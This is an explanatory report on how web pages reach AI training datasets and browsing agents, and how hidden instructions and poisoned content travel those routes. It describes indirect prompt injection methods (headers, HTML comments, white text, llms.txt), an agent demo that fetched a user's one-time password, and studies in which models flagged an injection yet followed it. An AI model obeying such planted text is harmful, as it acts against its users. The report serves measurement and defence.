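# How hidden and visually encoded web content reaches AI systems, and who can detect it

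## What happens to web content before an AI system reads it?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI search, on text and images that crawlers have collected from billions of web pages. Assistants and agents that run on a finished model also fetch live pages to answer questions or carry out tasks. In both cases, other software first copies the page, strips out its code, or converts it to an outline or a picture, so the model doesn't receive the page as a visitor sees it in a browser. Any of these steps can remove visible content or retain content that is hidden from visitors.

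The difference matters for security because almost anyone can put something on the web. An *injection route* is a way for someone outside an AI system to put content into what the system reads. A *training route* leads to a dataset that a developer uses to train a model, and a *use-time route* leads to what a finished model reads while doing a task.

A hypothetical small plant nursery publishes a web page of advice on pruning apple trees. The page has one paragraph of text, a photograph of a pruned tree, a link to a planting guide in PDF, and a comment box at the bottom. The nursery's owner controls most of the page, but anyone who leaves a comment controls part of it too.

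### From the crawl to the archive

A crawler is a program that downloads pages and follows their links to find more. The best-documented one is CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a nonprofit that keeps a public archive of web pages going back to 2008 and adds a new crawl about once a month. Its August 2026 crawl contains 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*).

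Common Crawl's archive may well not include the nursery's page. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the archive as a sample of the web that generally includes only some of a site's pages. Its crawler, CCBot, gives priority to addresses close to the core of the web's link structure, and a nursery with few links pointing to it is not close to that core. CCBot also obeys robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers should leave alone. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) sampled websites from the registry of Slovakia's .sk domain and found that 2.75% of the sites missing from a list based on Common Crawl blocked CCBot, compared with 0.35% of the sites on the list.

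According to Search Engine Journal, domains created after July 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for many websites, block AI crawlers by default. Google, whose threat-intelligence staff searched Common Crawl's archive for planted instructions, notes that the archive lacks most social media content because Common Crawl skips sites with login walls or anti-crawl directives. A site can also practise *cloaking*, which means sending AI crawlers or agents a different page from the one human visitors get. If the site's owner sends the altered page only to particular AI agents, the archive will hold only the harmless version.

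The archive's gaps are not random. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) describes the archive's coverage as neither complete nor uniform but still treats it as the best available stand-in for the crawlable web, which seems fair given the alternatives.

If CCBot fetches the nursery's page, it downloads what the server sends but never runs JavaScript, the code that many pages use to load more material after a browser opens them. If the nursery's comments load this way, they will be missing from the archived page. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined archived pages and ran test injections, and found that comments are generally in the page's static HTML, the code that the server sends at the start. The main content of automatically placed advertisements, however, did not appear in the text from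 the crawl.

Common Crawl then stores the page in three forms. The WARC file holds the server's full response, including the page's code. The WAT file holds metadata, such as the page's links and the response's headers (technical lines that a server sends ahead of the page). The WET file holds plain text. In the August 2026 crawl, the compressed WET files took up 5.84 tebibytes, about 7% of the WARC files' 84.78.

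Common Crawl generally archives the links to a web page's images but not the images themselves. Sebastian Nagel, an engineer at Common Crawl, wrote in a 2023 mailing-list thread, *Get the links to all files of a certain type*, that the crawler "tries hard to avoid fetching any images" or other media, and that HTML pages made up around 98% of the addresses it crawled. A linked document, such as a planting guide, has its own address and enters the archive only if the crawler, CCBot, also visits that address. The archived copy may be incomplete because Common Crawl truncates files at 5 mebibytes (1 mebibyte before March 2025), though its index flags the files it has truncated. Digital Corpora's *Types of Common Crawl Data used* describes a PDF collection whose creators downloaded the truncated files again from the web.

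### From the archive to a training dataset

Developers train on filtered versions of this archive, which they choose among, rather than on the unfiltered archive (Mozilla Foundation, 2024). The sequence of filters that determines which crawled content enters a training dataset is called the *curation pipeline*. Graf and colleagues rebuilt one from the published tools behind Dolma 3, an open dataset from the OLMo team.

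Processing begins with *text extraction*, which turns a page's code or a document file into plain text. The extractor discards menus, boilerplate and anything else it classifies as non-content. On the nursery's page, it keeps the paragraph and removes the navigation bar. It may keep or discard the comments, though most were kept in tests by Graf and colleagues. The extractor processes the code without rendering the page, so it has no direct information about what a visitor would see.

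The pipeline next applies simple rules to drop documents that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, have unusual word lengths, contain too many symbols for the number of words, or repeat themselves too much. A language filter then keeps a document only if a small classifier gives it a probability above 0.65 of being English and it contains at least two stop words (very common English words). A second classifier scores each document's quality against a threshold that depends on its topic. The pipeline then removes duplicate documents. Graf and colleagues also examined a further step, in which a language model rewrites the remaining text before training.

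None of these steps identifies who wrote a sentence or why. The filters also pass or reject whole documents, so whether a stranger's comment gets through depends largely on the rest of the page. If the nursery's advice is well written, the comment is more likely to pass with it. The Mozilla Foundation more broadly criticized the filters used to make popular versions of Common Crawl, calling them simplistic and often aimed at little more than pornography or leftover menu text.

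The result is a long file of plain text in which the nursery's page may be one entry among billions. Most entries in the open datasets come from Common Crawl. Graf and colleagues put its share at 97% of the documents available in Dolma 3 and at 100% for DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used datasets. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) also names Common Crawl as the source of C4, an older dataset from Google.

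### Where the photograph goes

CCBot normally doesn't download images, so the photograph leaves the text path at the crawl, but the archived page keeps a link that can later be used to collect the image for training. Vision-language models, which process both images and text, learn from images with accompanying text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes millions or billions of these images scraped from the web. Each training example is usually an *image–text pair*, which is an image with its caption or alt text. Alt text is a description that the page's author writes into the code for screen readers and for when the image fails to load.

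*Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes how the makers of two such collections, LAION and DataComp, built them. They searched Common Crawl's pages for image tags with alt text and recorded each image's address and text. Then they tried to download each image from its original address, which for the nursery is on its own server, not in the archive. They dropped exact duplicates and pairs whose image failed to download. LAION's makers also removed very short texts and images of extreme size, while DataComp's ran classifiers for sexual and toxic content. At this stage DataComp had 12.8 billion pairs. A last filter removed most of them based on their CLIP score, which measures how well an image and a text match.

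If the nursery's owner left the alt text blank, the photograph never reaches this stage. Missing alt text is common. Hong and colleagues cite a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had none. When there is alt text, the page's author chose it, often with search engines in mind, and it serves as the model's description of the picture.

Many image datasets list the web addresses of pictures rather than including the files, so each new user downloads the pictures again, and a file can change between downloads. Words inside a picture, such as a label hanging from a tree, stay out of the text dataset unless someone runs *optical character recognition* (OCR), which extracts text from an image's pixels. Without OCR, the filters applied to text don't check those words.

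### How much developers disclose

The makers of the datasets described above publish their methods, but most makers of the leading models do not. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) notes that the most capable language models are available only through proprietary interfaces, and that the strongest openly released ones typically come without their data, code and recipes. The paper's own model, Apertus 1.5, from a group of Swiss institutions, is one of the exceptions. Its makers publish a list of every training dataset and the code that prepared the data. They also apply robots.txt and similar opt-outs retroactively, so a block the nursery puts up today would also remove copies that crawlers took earlier.

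A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study, summarised on Common Crawl's website, found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's archive. For current commercial models, outsiders generally cannot tell which crawler fetched a page or which filters it passed. Graf and colleagues treat Common Crawl as a reasonable proxy for the pages that a standard crawler can reach. This is plausible for the crawl but less certain for the filters, because a company's filters could be much stricter or laxer than those of the open projects without outsiders knowing.

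### When an assistant fetches the page

The use-time route is much shorter because content does not have to pass through an archive or curation pipeline. When somebody asks an assistant when to prune an apple tree, the assistant finds the nursery's page, and a program fetches it and passes it to the model within the same conversation. The program may be a chatbot's search feature, a tool someone wrote to track prices, or an *agent*, a system in which the model can also act, for example by clicking buttons or filling in forms.

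The *page representation* is the form in which the program gives the page to the model. Five representations are in use, and two of them involve *rendering*, or drawing the page as a person would see it.

| Page representation | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | The words in the page's code | Tags, styling, response headers, pictures, most signs of where a passage stood |
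| HTML | The words, tags, alt text, link addresses, scripts and notes that programmers leave in the code | Response headers, the page's appearance, the contents of images |
| Raw server response | Everything in the HTML, plus the headers | The page's appearance, the contents of images |
| Structured snapshot | An outline of the rendered page: its text, its headings, and the links and buttons a user could operate | Most of the code, the headers, the exact look of the page |
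| Screenshot | Layout, colours, the photograph and any words in it | The code, the headers, the alt text, anything outside the captured area |

In plain text, the nursery's paragraph and its visitors' comments run together, and there may be little to show where the owner's words end and a stranger's begin. A screenshot includes the photograph, which plain text leaves out, but it misses the comments if it covers only the top of the page. To feed the screenshot to a language model, a typical design, as Vo describes it, cuts the image into small squares, perhaps 16 pixels on a side, and turns each into a list of numbers that the model can process alongside words.

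The representation of a web page affects how often a model follows instructions planted in it. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) took 100 different instructions aimed at AI systems that they had found on real web pages. They gave the pages to 13 models in every representation except the screenshot and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% each with HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% with raw responses. Their explanation is that many of the instructions were in hidden parts of the page, and that code or a snapshot preserves the signs of hiding, while plain text makes the instruction look like any other sentence.

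The longer formats seem safer partly because some models failed before answering, so they could not follow any hidden instructions. Raw responses led to errors in 25.8% of runs and HTML in 20.3%, because the pages were too long for some models to process. The experiment also measured summaries rather than the behavior of complete agents, which differ widely in their tools and safeguards.

### Indirect prompt injection and data poisoning

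Someone who wants to exploit the nursery's comment box can target either path. To sell a brand of pruning saw, for example, they could leave a comment that tells AI systems to recommend it. Such a comment is an *indirect prompt injection*, an instruction placed in outside content, such as a web page, that a model may follow as if its user had given it. This can work because, as Khodayari and colleagues explain, many applications put their developer's instructions and other people's text into a single stream of language, with no reliable way to separate them.

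The other way is to post comments on many websites claiming that the brand outlasts all others, and wait for crawlers to collect them. This is *data poisoning*, which means placing content in training data to change what the trained model does. Graf and colleagues distinguish two purposes. An attacker may want to make the model repeat particular claims to its users, or to damage the model, for instance by making it answer certain phrases with nonsense.

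The injected instruction can take effect as soon as an assistant opens the page, but it affects only people whose assistants read that page. The poisoned claim must first get through a crawl, a curation pipeline, a training run and a release, and it may drop out at any stage. The attacker cannot choose which of the planted comments end up in the dataset, but a poisoned model spreads the claim to users who have never heard of the nursery.

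The largest practical difference is in how the problem can be fixed. If the nursery's owner deletes an injected comment, the next assistant to fetch the page gets a clean copy, though the deletion doesn't undo what an agent has already done. Deleting the comment does little once a crawler has copied the page. Common Crawl's WARC files, for example, cannot be changed once written. If a model has already trained on the text, Graf and colleagues warn that the repair may require retraining it from scratch.

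### Who could notice

Whether a person could detect planted content depends first on whether a browser shows it. Some content is *never displayed*, such as response headers, metadata and programmers' notes, which are sent with the page but which no browser draws on it. Other content is *displayed but suppressed*. The browser draws it, but its styling keeps it from view, for example because the letters are tiny or have the colour of the background. A third kind is *visible but easy to overlook*, like the fortieth comment under an article. To find the first two kinds, somebody has to inspect the code or the styling, which visitors rarely do. An attentive reader can find the third kind on a page, but the datasets used to train AI systems are far too large for people to read.

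An automated filter can detect hidden or visually encoded content only if it receives that content and can tell it from ordinary material. A filter that works on extracted text does not receive the pixels of the photograph, and one that scans an archive does not receive a page that a cloaking site sends only to certain agents. Google had trouble distinguishing malicious content from ordinary material when it searched Common Crawl for typical phrases of prompt injection. Most of the matches were harmless research papers, security articles and educational posts about prompt injection itself. Google's staff needed a language model to judge the intent of each passage, and then people to check the results.

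The two tests can give opposite results for the same page. An instruction in the nursery's response headers is invisible to visitors, and neither a filter on extracted text nor a model that trains on that text receives it. The comment praising the saw is visible to everyone and reaches every text filter, but it looks just like a comment from a satisfied customer.

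## How can a web page hold text that software reads and visitors do not see?

When a browser opens a web page, the server's reply contains far more text than appears on the screen. The reply begins with headers, followed by the HTML, which holds the page's words along with notes, labels and data intended for programs. The browser draws the page by applying style rules to the HTML, which set the size, colour and position of each element. Visitors may not see some text because the browser never draws it or because the style rules keep it out of sight.

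Comet, Perplexity's commercial AI browser, has followed instructions hidden in HTML comments and in white text on a white background. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes a demonstration by the security team of Brave, a browser company, in which a user asked Comet to summarise a page containing these instructions. Comet then acted on other sites as instructed, for instance by fetching a one-time password from the user's email.

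### Text that browsers never display

The largest collection of real examples comes from Khodayari and colleagues, who searched web archives and internet-scanning services for typical phrases of prompt injection and confirmed 15,387 instances. About half of them (7,887) were in response headers. A header consists of a name and a value. The standard values are mostly short codes, dates and numbers, but site operators can add headers with their own names, and browsers ignore names they don't recognise. Most of the instructions in headers used one of two invented names, X-AI (6,535 instances) or X-LLM (1,022).

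A defender can find such an instruction by listing a response's headers and looking for whole sentences, since commands to a language model serve no purpose in standard headers. Khodayari and colleagues trusted this signal enough to accept every match in a header as genuine, but they reviewed matches in page bodies for context. Most outsiders, such as someone who can only post in the plant nursery's comment box, cannot add a header because that requires control of the server or of a service that relays its traffic.

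Another 1,996 instances were in structured data, a block of labelled facts that a site includes for search engines, such as the nursery's opening hours or the price of a tree. Here the signal is a command in a field that should contain a name, a date or a number. Description fields are harder to check because they normally contain prose.

Another 675 instances were in comments, the notes that programmers leave in code, split almost evenly between HTML and JavaScript. Anyone who opens the page's source can read these comments, and one addressed to an AI system stands out among notes written for colleagues. A scan that only checks whether a page has comments would be useless, though, because ordinary sites are full of them.

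Page metadata held 221 instances. Some were in tags with made-up names such as "llm-directive". Others were in the fields that social networks and messaging apps use to build link previews, so the text could reach an AI system that reads only the preview. Eight were in page titles, which Khodayari and colleagues group with the undisplayed channels even though browsers show the title on the tab.

HTML elements can also carry text in their attributes, such as the alt text of the nursery's photograph or a data attribute, a label that the page's own scripts read. A defender has to extract these values separately, because a search of the page's visible words will not include them.

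Some instructions are in separate files that sites publish at predictable addresses for automated visitors. Examples include sitemap.xml, which lists a site's pages for crawlers, and security.txt, which lists where researchers can report a vulnerability. Khodayari and colleagues found 284 injections in such files, on 13 sites. A defender has to request each file by its address to find these injections, because inspecting every page of the site would not reveal them.

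A newer file of this kind is llms.txt, which Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed in September 2024. It gives a language model a short summary of a site and annotated links, so the model doesn't have to work through the HTML. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. About 68% came from templates, and the site builder Wix alone accounted for 41%. Many site owners may therefore not know that they have an llms.txt file, or what it contains.

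Serious injections in llms.txt files are rare. A search for known wordings put ten files in the most severe class, but Common Crawl read all ten and found a real injection in only four. One of the four was a security researcher's clearly labelled trap. The false alarms included an engineer's blog about how language models work. Gentler attempts at influence were more common. The search found 102 files with promotional instructions, such as to always recommend a product, and 3,793 with mild steering, such as advice to focus on certain pages. These counts are lower bounds because the search could only find wordings on its list.

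Few AI systems seem to read llms.txt files, so it is unclear how much this matters in practice. Common Crawl cites a study of 137,210 domains by the search-marketing company Ahrefs, in which 97% of the llms.txt files received no requests.

### Text that styling keeps out of sight

The second method uses ordinary page text. The browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements and works out each element's final style from all the rules that apply to it. A defender can load the page in a real browser and search the tree for text whose final style or position would stop a person from seeing it. Reading the HTML alone is often not enough, because style rules may be in separate files and scripts may change them after the page loads.

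The table lists the signals that Khodayari and colleagues used, the number of instances that met each one, and ordinary uses of the same technique.

| How the text escapes notice | Signal in the rendered page | Instances | Ordinary uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | Contrast between letters and background below 4.5:1 | 2,397 | Pale grey dates and captions |
| Cover | Another element lies on top of the text | 1,860 | Cookie notices, pop-ups |
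| Place on the page | Text lies outside the visible window | 1,802 | Anything a visitor must scroll to |
| Tiny letters | Font size of about 1 pixel or less | 1,358 | Few |
| Tiny box | Element's width or height is 1 pixel or less | 851 | Labels for screen readers |
| Switched-off element | A style rule stops the browser from drawing it | 281 | Closed menus and tabs |
| Clipping | A style rule cuts away the area containing the text | 108 | Labels for screen readers |
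| Layering | Text lies behind the page's other layers | 29 | Decorative backgrounds |
| Transparency | Opacity of zero | 20 | Text that fades in |
| Large offset | Text is shifted far off the page | 20 | Links that keyboard users can reveal |

The counts add up to 8,726, but only 2,703 instances were classified as hidden by styling, so the average instance met more than three of the criteria. The most common combination was tiny, low-contrast text underneath another element.

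Several signs of hiding together are more suspicious than one, but they don't prove that the text is malicious. Accessible sites often combine a tiny box with clipping so that a screen reader can read out a label that sighted visitors don't need. A defender still has to read the text and judge whether it describes the page for a person or contains instructions for a machine.

These checks examine an element's style, so they miss invisible characters and altered fonts, where the style looks normal. They also examine only the copy of the page that the server sends them, and a cloaking site may send them a harmless one.

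### How many of the instructions could a visitor have seen?

Headers, structured data, comments and metadata contained 10,779 of the 15,387 instances (70%). The other 4,608 were in HTML elements, where visibility depends on styling. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues opened the pages in an automated copy of Chrome, waited 30 seconds for scripts to run, located each instruction and tested it against the criteria in the table.

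They classified 2,703 of the 4,608 instances as hidden and 236 as visible. Another 1,583 had disappeared from their pages since the original crawl, and 86 were on pages that could not be loaded. Adding the 2,703 hidden instances to those in undisplayed channels gives 13,482 non-visible instances, close to 88% of the total.

The share of instructions that were visible is uncertain because a third of them were gone before the browser could inspect them. Khodayari and colleagues report that 5.1% of the instructions in HTML elements were visible, but their total includes the missing ones. Of the 2,939 that the browser could inspect, 8% were visible. The share at the time of the crawl may have been higher still, because moderators are more likely to delete a strange sentence that readers can see and complain about. Expired listings and edited forms also explain some of the removals, but there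 is no obvious reason why they would affect visible and hidden instructions differently.

### Are the criteria too strict?

The contrast criterion is the easiest to test. The threshold of 4.5:1 comes from the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, an international standard, which set it as the minimum for normal-sized text so that people with moderately poor eyesight can read it. The standard defines contrast as

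contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

where L₁ is the relative luminance (roughly, the brightness) of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one. Luminance runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. To compute it, one first divides each of a colour's red, green and blue values by 255 to get a number c between 0 and 1. Except for very dark values, which have a simpler rule, each c is then converted to ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4. The luminance is the weighted sum of the three results:

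L = 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue

For example, the grey that web designers write as #777777 has red, green and blue values of 119, so c is 119/255, or about 0.467, for each. The conversion gives about 0.184 for each, and since the weights add up to 1, the luminance is also about 0.184. On a white background, the contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.234, or about 4.48.

Text in this grey therefore counts as non-visible, although most people can read it easily. The next darker grey, #767676, has a contrast ratio of about 4.54:1 and passes, yet hardly anyone could tell the two apart. White text on white has a ratio of exactly 1:1. The threshold is reasonable for judging whether a page is comfortable to read, but it is far too high for detecting hidden text.

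The criterion for text outside the visible window has a similar problem. Most web pages are longer than one screen, and this test counted text further down as non-visible even though a visitor could scroll to it. The criterion applied on 131 of the 139 hosts where Khodayari and colleagues found text hidden by styling, while low contrast, the next most widespread, applied on 54. The window criterion probably also distorts another of their results. 69% of the visible instructions were at the top left of the page, and they suggest that people who write such instructions favour early positions, but instructions lower on the page had already been classified as non-visible.

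Checking whether another element covers the text is more reliable, but the automated browser would have recorded a sentence as covered even if it was only under a cookie notice that the visitor could close.

Most of the instances still count as non-visible under a stricter definition. Of the instances hidden by styling, this definition includes only the 1,358 with letters about one pixel high or smaller, which nobody can read. It also excludes the eight page titles from the undisplayed channels. That leaves 12,129 non-visible instances, or 79% of the total. The real figure is probably between 79% and 88%, if the vanished instructions are left out of the hidden count.

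### What changes when a model receives plain text?

Hidden text matters only if it reaches a model and affects what the model does. Khodayari and colleagues tested this in a summarising experiment with 5,200 runs, one for each combination of 100 planted instructions, 13 models and four page representations. Reviewers read every answer to see whether the model had followed the instruction.

Models followed hidden instructions most often when they received the page as plain text, in 3.9% of runs, because plain text keeps the hidden words but not the signs that they were hidden. An instruction in white letters on the nursery's page would become an ordinary line between two sentences about pruning. In HTML, the same line might have a style that sets its colour to white, or be inside an element whose name suggests that it is for screen readers. A model can use these clues, although some are missing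 from the HTML when the style rules are in a separate file.

The conversion can also remove the instruction before it reaches the model. An instruction in a header reaches the model only in the raw server response, and one in a comment is normally lost in plain text. A structured snapshot usually leaves out elements that a style rule has switched off. The rate for each representation still counts all 100 instructions, including those the conversion removed. The rate for snapshots may therefore be low partly because some models never received the instruction, and the 3.9% for plain text probably understates how often models obey an instruction that does reach them.

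The runs that failed because the input was too long also complicate the results. The fourth column below excludes them. The last column counts 8% of them as compliant, which is the rate for small models on plain text and the highest in the experiment. Both columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Page representation | Complied | Failed with an error | Complied, among completed runs | Complied, if 8% of failed runs had done so |
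|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Structured snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Raw server response | 0.2% | 25.8% | 0.3% | 2.3% |

Even under the pessimistic assumption, HTML and raw responses have lower rates than plain text. These rates reflect small counts. With 1,300 runs for each representation, 3.9% is about 51 runs and 0.2% is about three.

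The reviewers also recorded whether a model pointed out the injection. The closed-source models did so in 25.1% of runs, medium-sized models in 20.7%, large models in 13.8%, and small models (up to 8 billion parameters) in 4.8%. Size may not be the main cause of these differences. The closed-source group has only two members, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. The large group includes Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, while three of the five medium models belong to the 2026 Qwen 3.5 family.

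In six runs, a model identified the injected instruction but followed it anyway, for example by switching to German or by giving the requested output alongside a warning about the page.

### How well do detectors that read HTML work?

A detector can examine a page before the agent's model reads it, so the agent doesn't have to rely on the model's judgement. The simplest detectors look for signs that text is hidden. *The Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes one that runs in the browser and reads the final style of each element in the page's text. Its prototype mainly checks transparency and font size, and doesn't compute contrast. In Khodayari and colleagues' collection, checking those two properties would catch at most 1,378 of the 2,703 instructions hidden by styling, or about half. Adding contrast would catch many more, but a threshold of 4.5:1 would also flag a lot of harmless grey text.

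Other detectors use a language model to judge the content. In *BrowseSafe*, Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models on 14,719 synthetic HTML pages, with and without injections. The models were better at spotting instructions in comments, data attributes and hidden form fields than instructions worked into visible text. Instructions in rewritten footers and table cells were the hardest to spot. A detector can use location to identify an instruction in a hidden field, but it has only the meaning to judge by when an instruction reads like part of the page.

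Zhang and colleagues also found that detection was less accurate when instructions were camouflaged as ordinary business language. Balanced accuracy was 74.6% for these instructions and 84.9% for openly worded commands. This measure averages a detector's success on malicious pages and on harmless ones, so a detector cannot score well by giving the same answer every time.

Detectors were also less accurate on pages with harmless hidden content. Real sites use comments, hidden form fields and accessibility text for legitimate purposes, so the test pages included harmless examples of each. Average accuracy was 90.2% on pages with none of these examples and 81.2% on pages with three. This suggests that many detectors had partly learned to treat complicated pages as dangerous.

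Synthetic pages may differ from what agents encounter on the web. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took most of the injections in *BrowseSafe++* from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They rewrote the surrounding text to protect privacy and paired each malicious page with a clean version, for a total of 38,675 pairs. They required every injection to appear in the HTML, in Markdown (plain text with simple marks for headings and links), in an accessibility tree (a structured snapshot of the page) and in a screenshot, so that no instructions would be lost in conversion.

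The same rule makes the set a poor test of hidden text, because an instruction that shows up in a screenshot is not well hidden. About 8% of the pages carry labels such as "HTML comment" or "hidden text", which seems to conflict with the rule unless the labels record where the instruction originally appeared. The set may also be easier than the open web. It includes only pages that an existing classifier flagged or that matched a list of typical phrases, and three language models then voted on which to keep, so it excludes attacks that all of these methods miss.

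On HTML, the best general-purpose model was GPT-6 Astra, with an F1 score of 91.6. F1 combines the share of attacks that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and 100 is perfect. But Astra flagged 14.3% of the clean pages. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, Astra would raise about 143 false alarms for every real attack. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4.0% of clean pages, but its F1 was lower, at 86.5.

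Chen and colleagues also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on pairs from the set. On HTML, it reached an F1 of 98.3 and flagged 1.4% of clean pages. It cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, while the leading general models cost at least $18.95. This comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard because it was trained on pages made in the same way as the test pages. On Markdown with the same injected text, its F1 fell to 93.3 and its false alarm rate rose to 7.4%. The markup seems to help it, but it may also have learned traces that the researchers' editing left in the HTML.

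Using more than one representation could help weaker detectors. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 73.7% of attacks with its best single text representation and 87.7% when an alarm on any of the three counted as a detection. But false alarms from each representation would add up in the same way.

The experiment also supports the finding that a model can recognise an injection without resisting it. Fifteen models classified each page and, in a separate run, carried out a task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page when asked to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 1.6%. The model that judged the answers counted any movement towards the planted instruction as following it, even if the attack did not fully succeed.

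A detector that blocks most malicious pages can still fail when an attacker keeps revising the injected instruction. Chen and colleagues placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. An automated attacker had up to 64 attempts at each task, starting with the original injection and revising it after each failure. The detector blocked 94.5% of the original malicious pages, but within the allowed attempts the attacker succeeded on 84.2% of tasks, compared with 93.6% without the detector. The agent also completed fewer harmless tasks with the detector (91.2%) than without it (97.9%). The detector read Markdown in this test and might have stopped more attacks if it had read the HTML.

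## How common are hidden instructions on the web, and how hard are they to find?

Instructions aimed at AI systems are rare on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion URLs from Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They found genuine injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They then added records from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet and store servers' responses, which brought the collection to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts. Only the Common Crawl data can be used to estimate how common the instructions are, because they used Censys and Shodan to find more examples rather than to sample the web.

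At that rate, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would come across one of these instructions about every 3.4 years. But agents don't open pages at random, and the rate varies by site. It was lowest among the 10,000 most popular domains and highest among those ranked between 100,000 and 1 million. Sites for job listings, web hosting, shopping and phone services had higher rates even among popular domains, while banks and airlines had lower rates. An agent that fills in job applications probably comes across planted instructions more often than one that checks flight times.

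Many of the 15,387 instances are near copies of one another. Khodayari and colleagues ignored capitalization and punctuation, replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders, and compared the sets of meaningful words that remained. They assigned instructions to the same template when the overlap exceeded 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. This produced 363 templates, of which 54 covered 95% of the instances. The most common template accounted for 3,504 instances on 2,722 pages, while 144 templates appeared only once each and together made up less than 1% of the collection.

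A filter that recognised those 54 templates would catch nearly everything in the collection, but it would probably catch a smaller share of the hidden instructions on the web. The collection contains only text that matched a phrase on the search list, and texts that share a phrase tend to resemble each other in other ways.

The repetition doesn't prove a coordinated campaign either. The X-LLM header appeared on 1,017 hosts, half of those in the collection, and nearly always on only one page per host. That would fit a hosting company or software that adds the same header to many sites. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found shared templates in their own monitoring and took them as a sign of organised tooling, but they found no evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

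### Who writes the instructions, and why?

Site operators place most hidden instructions themselves. Across all three sources, 78.4% of the instances were in content from the site itself (80.6% in the Common Crawl data), and 20.1% were in content that somebody had placed on a third party's platform. Only 1.4%, a little over 200 instances, came from users' interactions with a site, a category that would include a stranger's comment on the plant nursery's page. The true share from strangers is likely higher, because Common Crawl lacks most social media, where users write nearly everything.

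Two researchers read the instructions in groups of similar meaning and labelled each group's purpose. An instruction could receive several labels, so the counts below add up to more than 15,387.

| Aim | Instances | Hosts | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disruption | 8,894 | 1,864 | Answer with random or endlessly repeated text |
| Data protection | 4,093 | 1,795 | Don't train on this page or reuse the personal details on it |
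| Detecting bots | 3,096 | 245 | Put a certain word in the reply, so that an automated visitor gives itself away |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do something else |
| Promotion | 1,521 | 139 | Praise a product, or treat the page as the authority on its subject |
| Data theft | 13 | 10 | Reveal secret keys or the developer's instructions |

Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two overlap heavily. The host counts for these aims add up to 3,659 across only 2,042 hosts, so at least 1,617 hosts have both. Since 1,389 hosts had just one instruction each, at least 964 hosts had a single instruction with both labels. One example tells the model to return random numbers and then declares that any company training on the site gives up its intellectual property. This looks more like a site owner trying to keep scrapers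 away than an attack on the users of an AI system.

Instructions that could do serious damage were much rarer. Of these, 157 contained commands for deleting a database or a computer's files, and 13 were requests for secrets. Some promotional instructions had a narrow target, such as the 48 meant to make hiring software favour a job candidate.

Bot detection is the aim most likely to affect an agent working for an honest user. Of the bot-detection instructions, 2,499 told any AI system to include some sign in its response, often in places like application forms, forums and sign-up pages. Another 598 were honeypots, traps meant to get an agent to do something revealing, such as contacting an outside address. The honeypots were on only 41 pages, an average of almost 15 per page, so counting instances makes them seem more widespread than they are.

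### How long have the instructions been there?

To find out how old the instructions were, Khodayari and colleagues looked for earlier copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive, which keeps dated snapshots of websites. They accepted copies from within a week of the date they wanted and ran the same search on them.

| Time before October 2025 | Pages with an archived copy | Copies that already held an injection |
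|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 9,236 | 8,600 (93.1%) |
| 6 months | 8,896 | 6,877 (77.3%) |
| 12 months | 8,620 | 5,672 (65.8%) |

These figures give the age of the instructions that were online in October 2025. An instruction posted in March and deleted in June would be missing from the table, so we can't use the figures to work out how long instructions usually last or whether the total grew. About a third of the archived pages acquired their instruction during the year, but nobody knows how many instructions were removed from other pages.

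The instructions look less durable when followed forward from October 2025. About a third of those in HTML elements had gone by January 2026. The two results are compatible if the collection mixes long-lived and short-lived instructions. For example, a line in a job advert disappears when the advert expires, while a header can stay in a server's settings for years.

Long-lived instructions matter more for the training route. The crawls are roughly monthly, so an instruction that has been online for a year has had about a dozen chances to enter the archive.

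### What did Google and later researchers find?

Google published its own scan of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its staff first ran a phrase search, then used Google's language model, Gemini, to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's narrative. People then reviewed the results.

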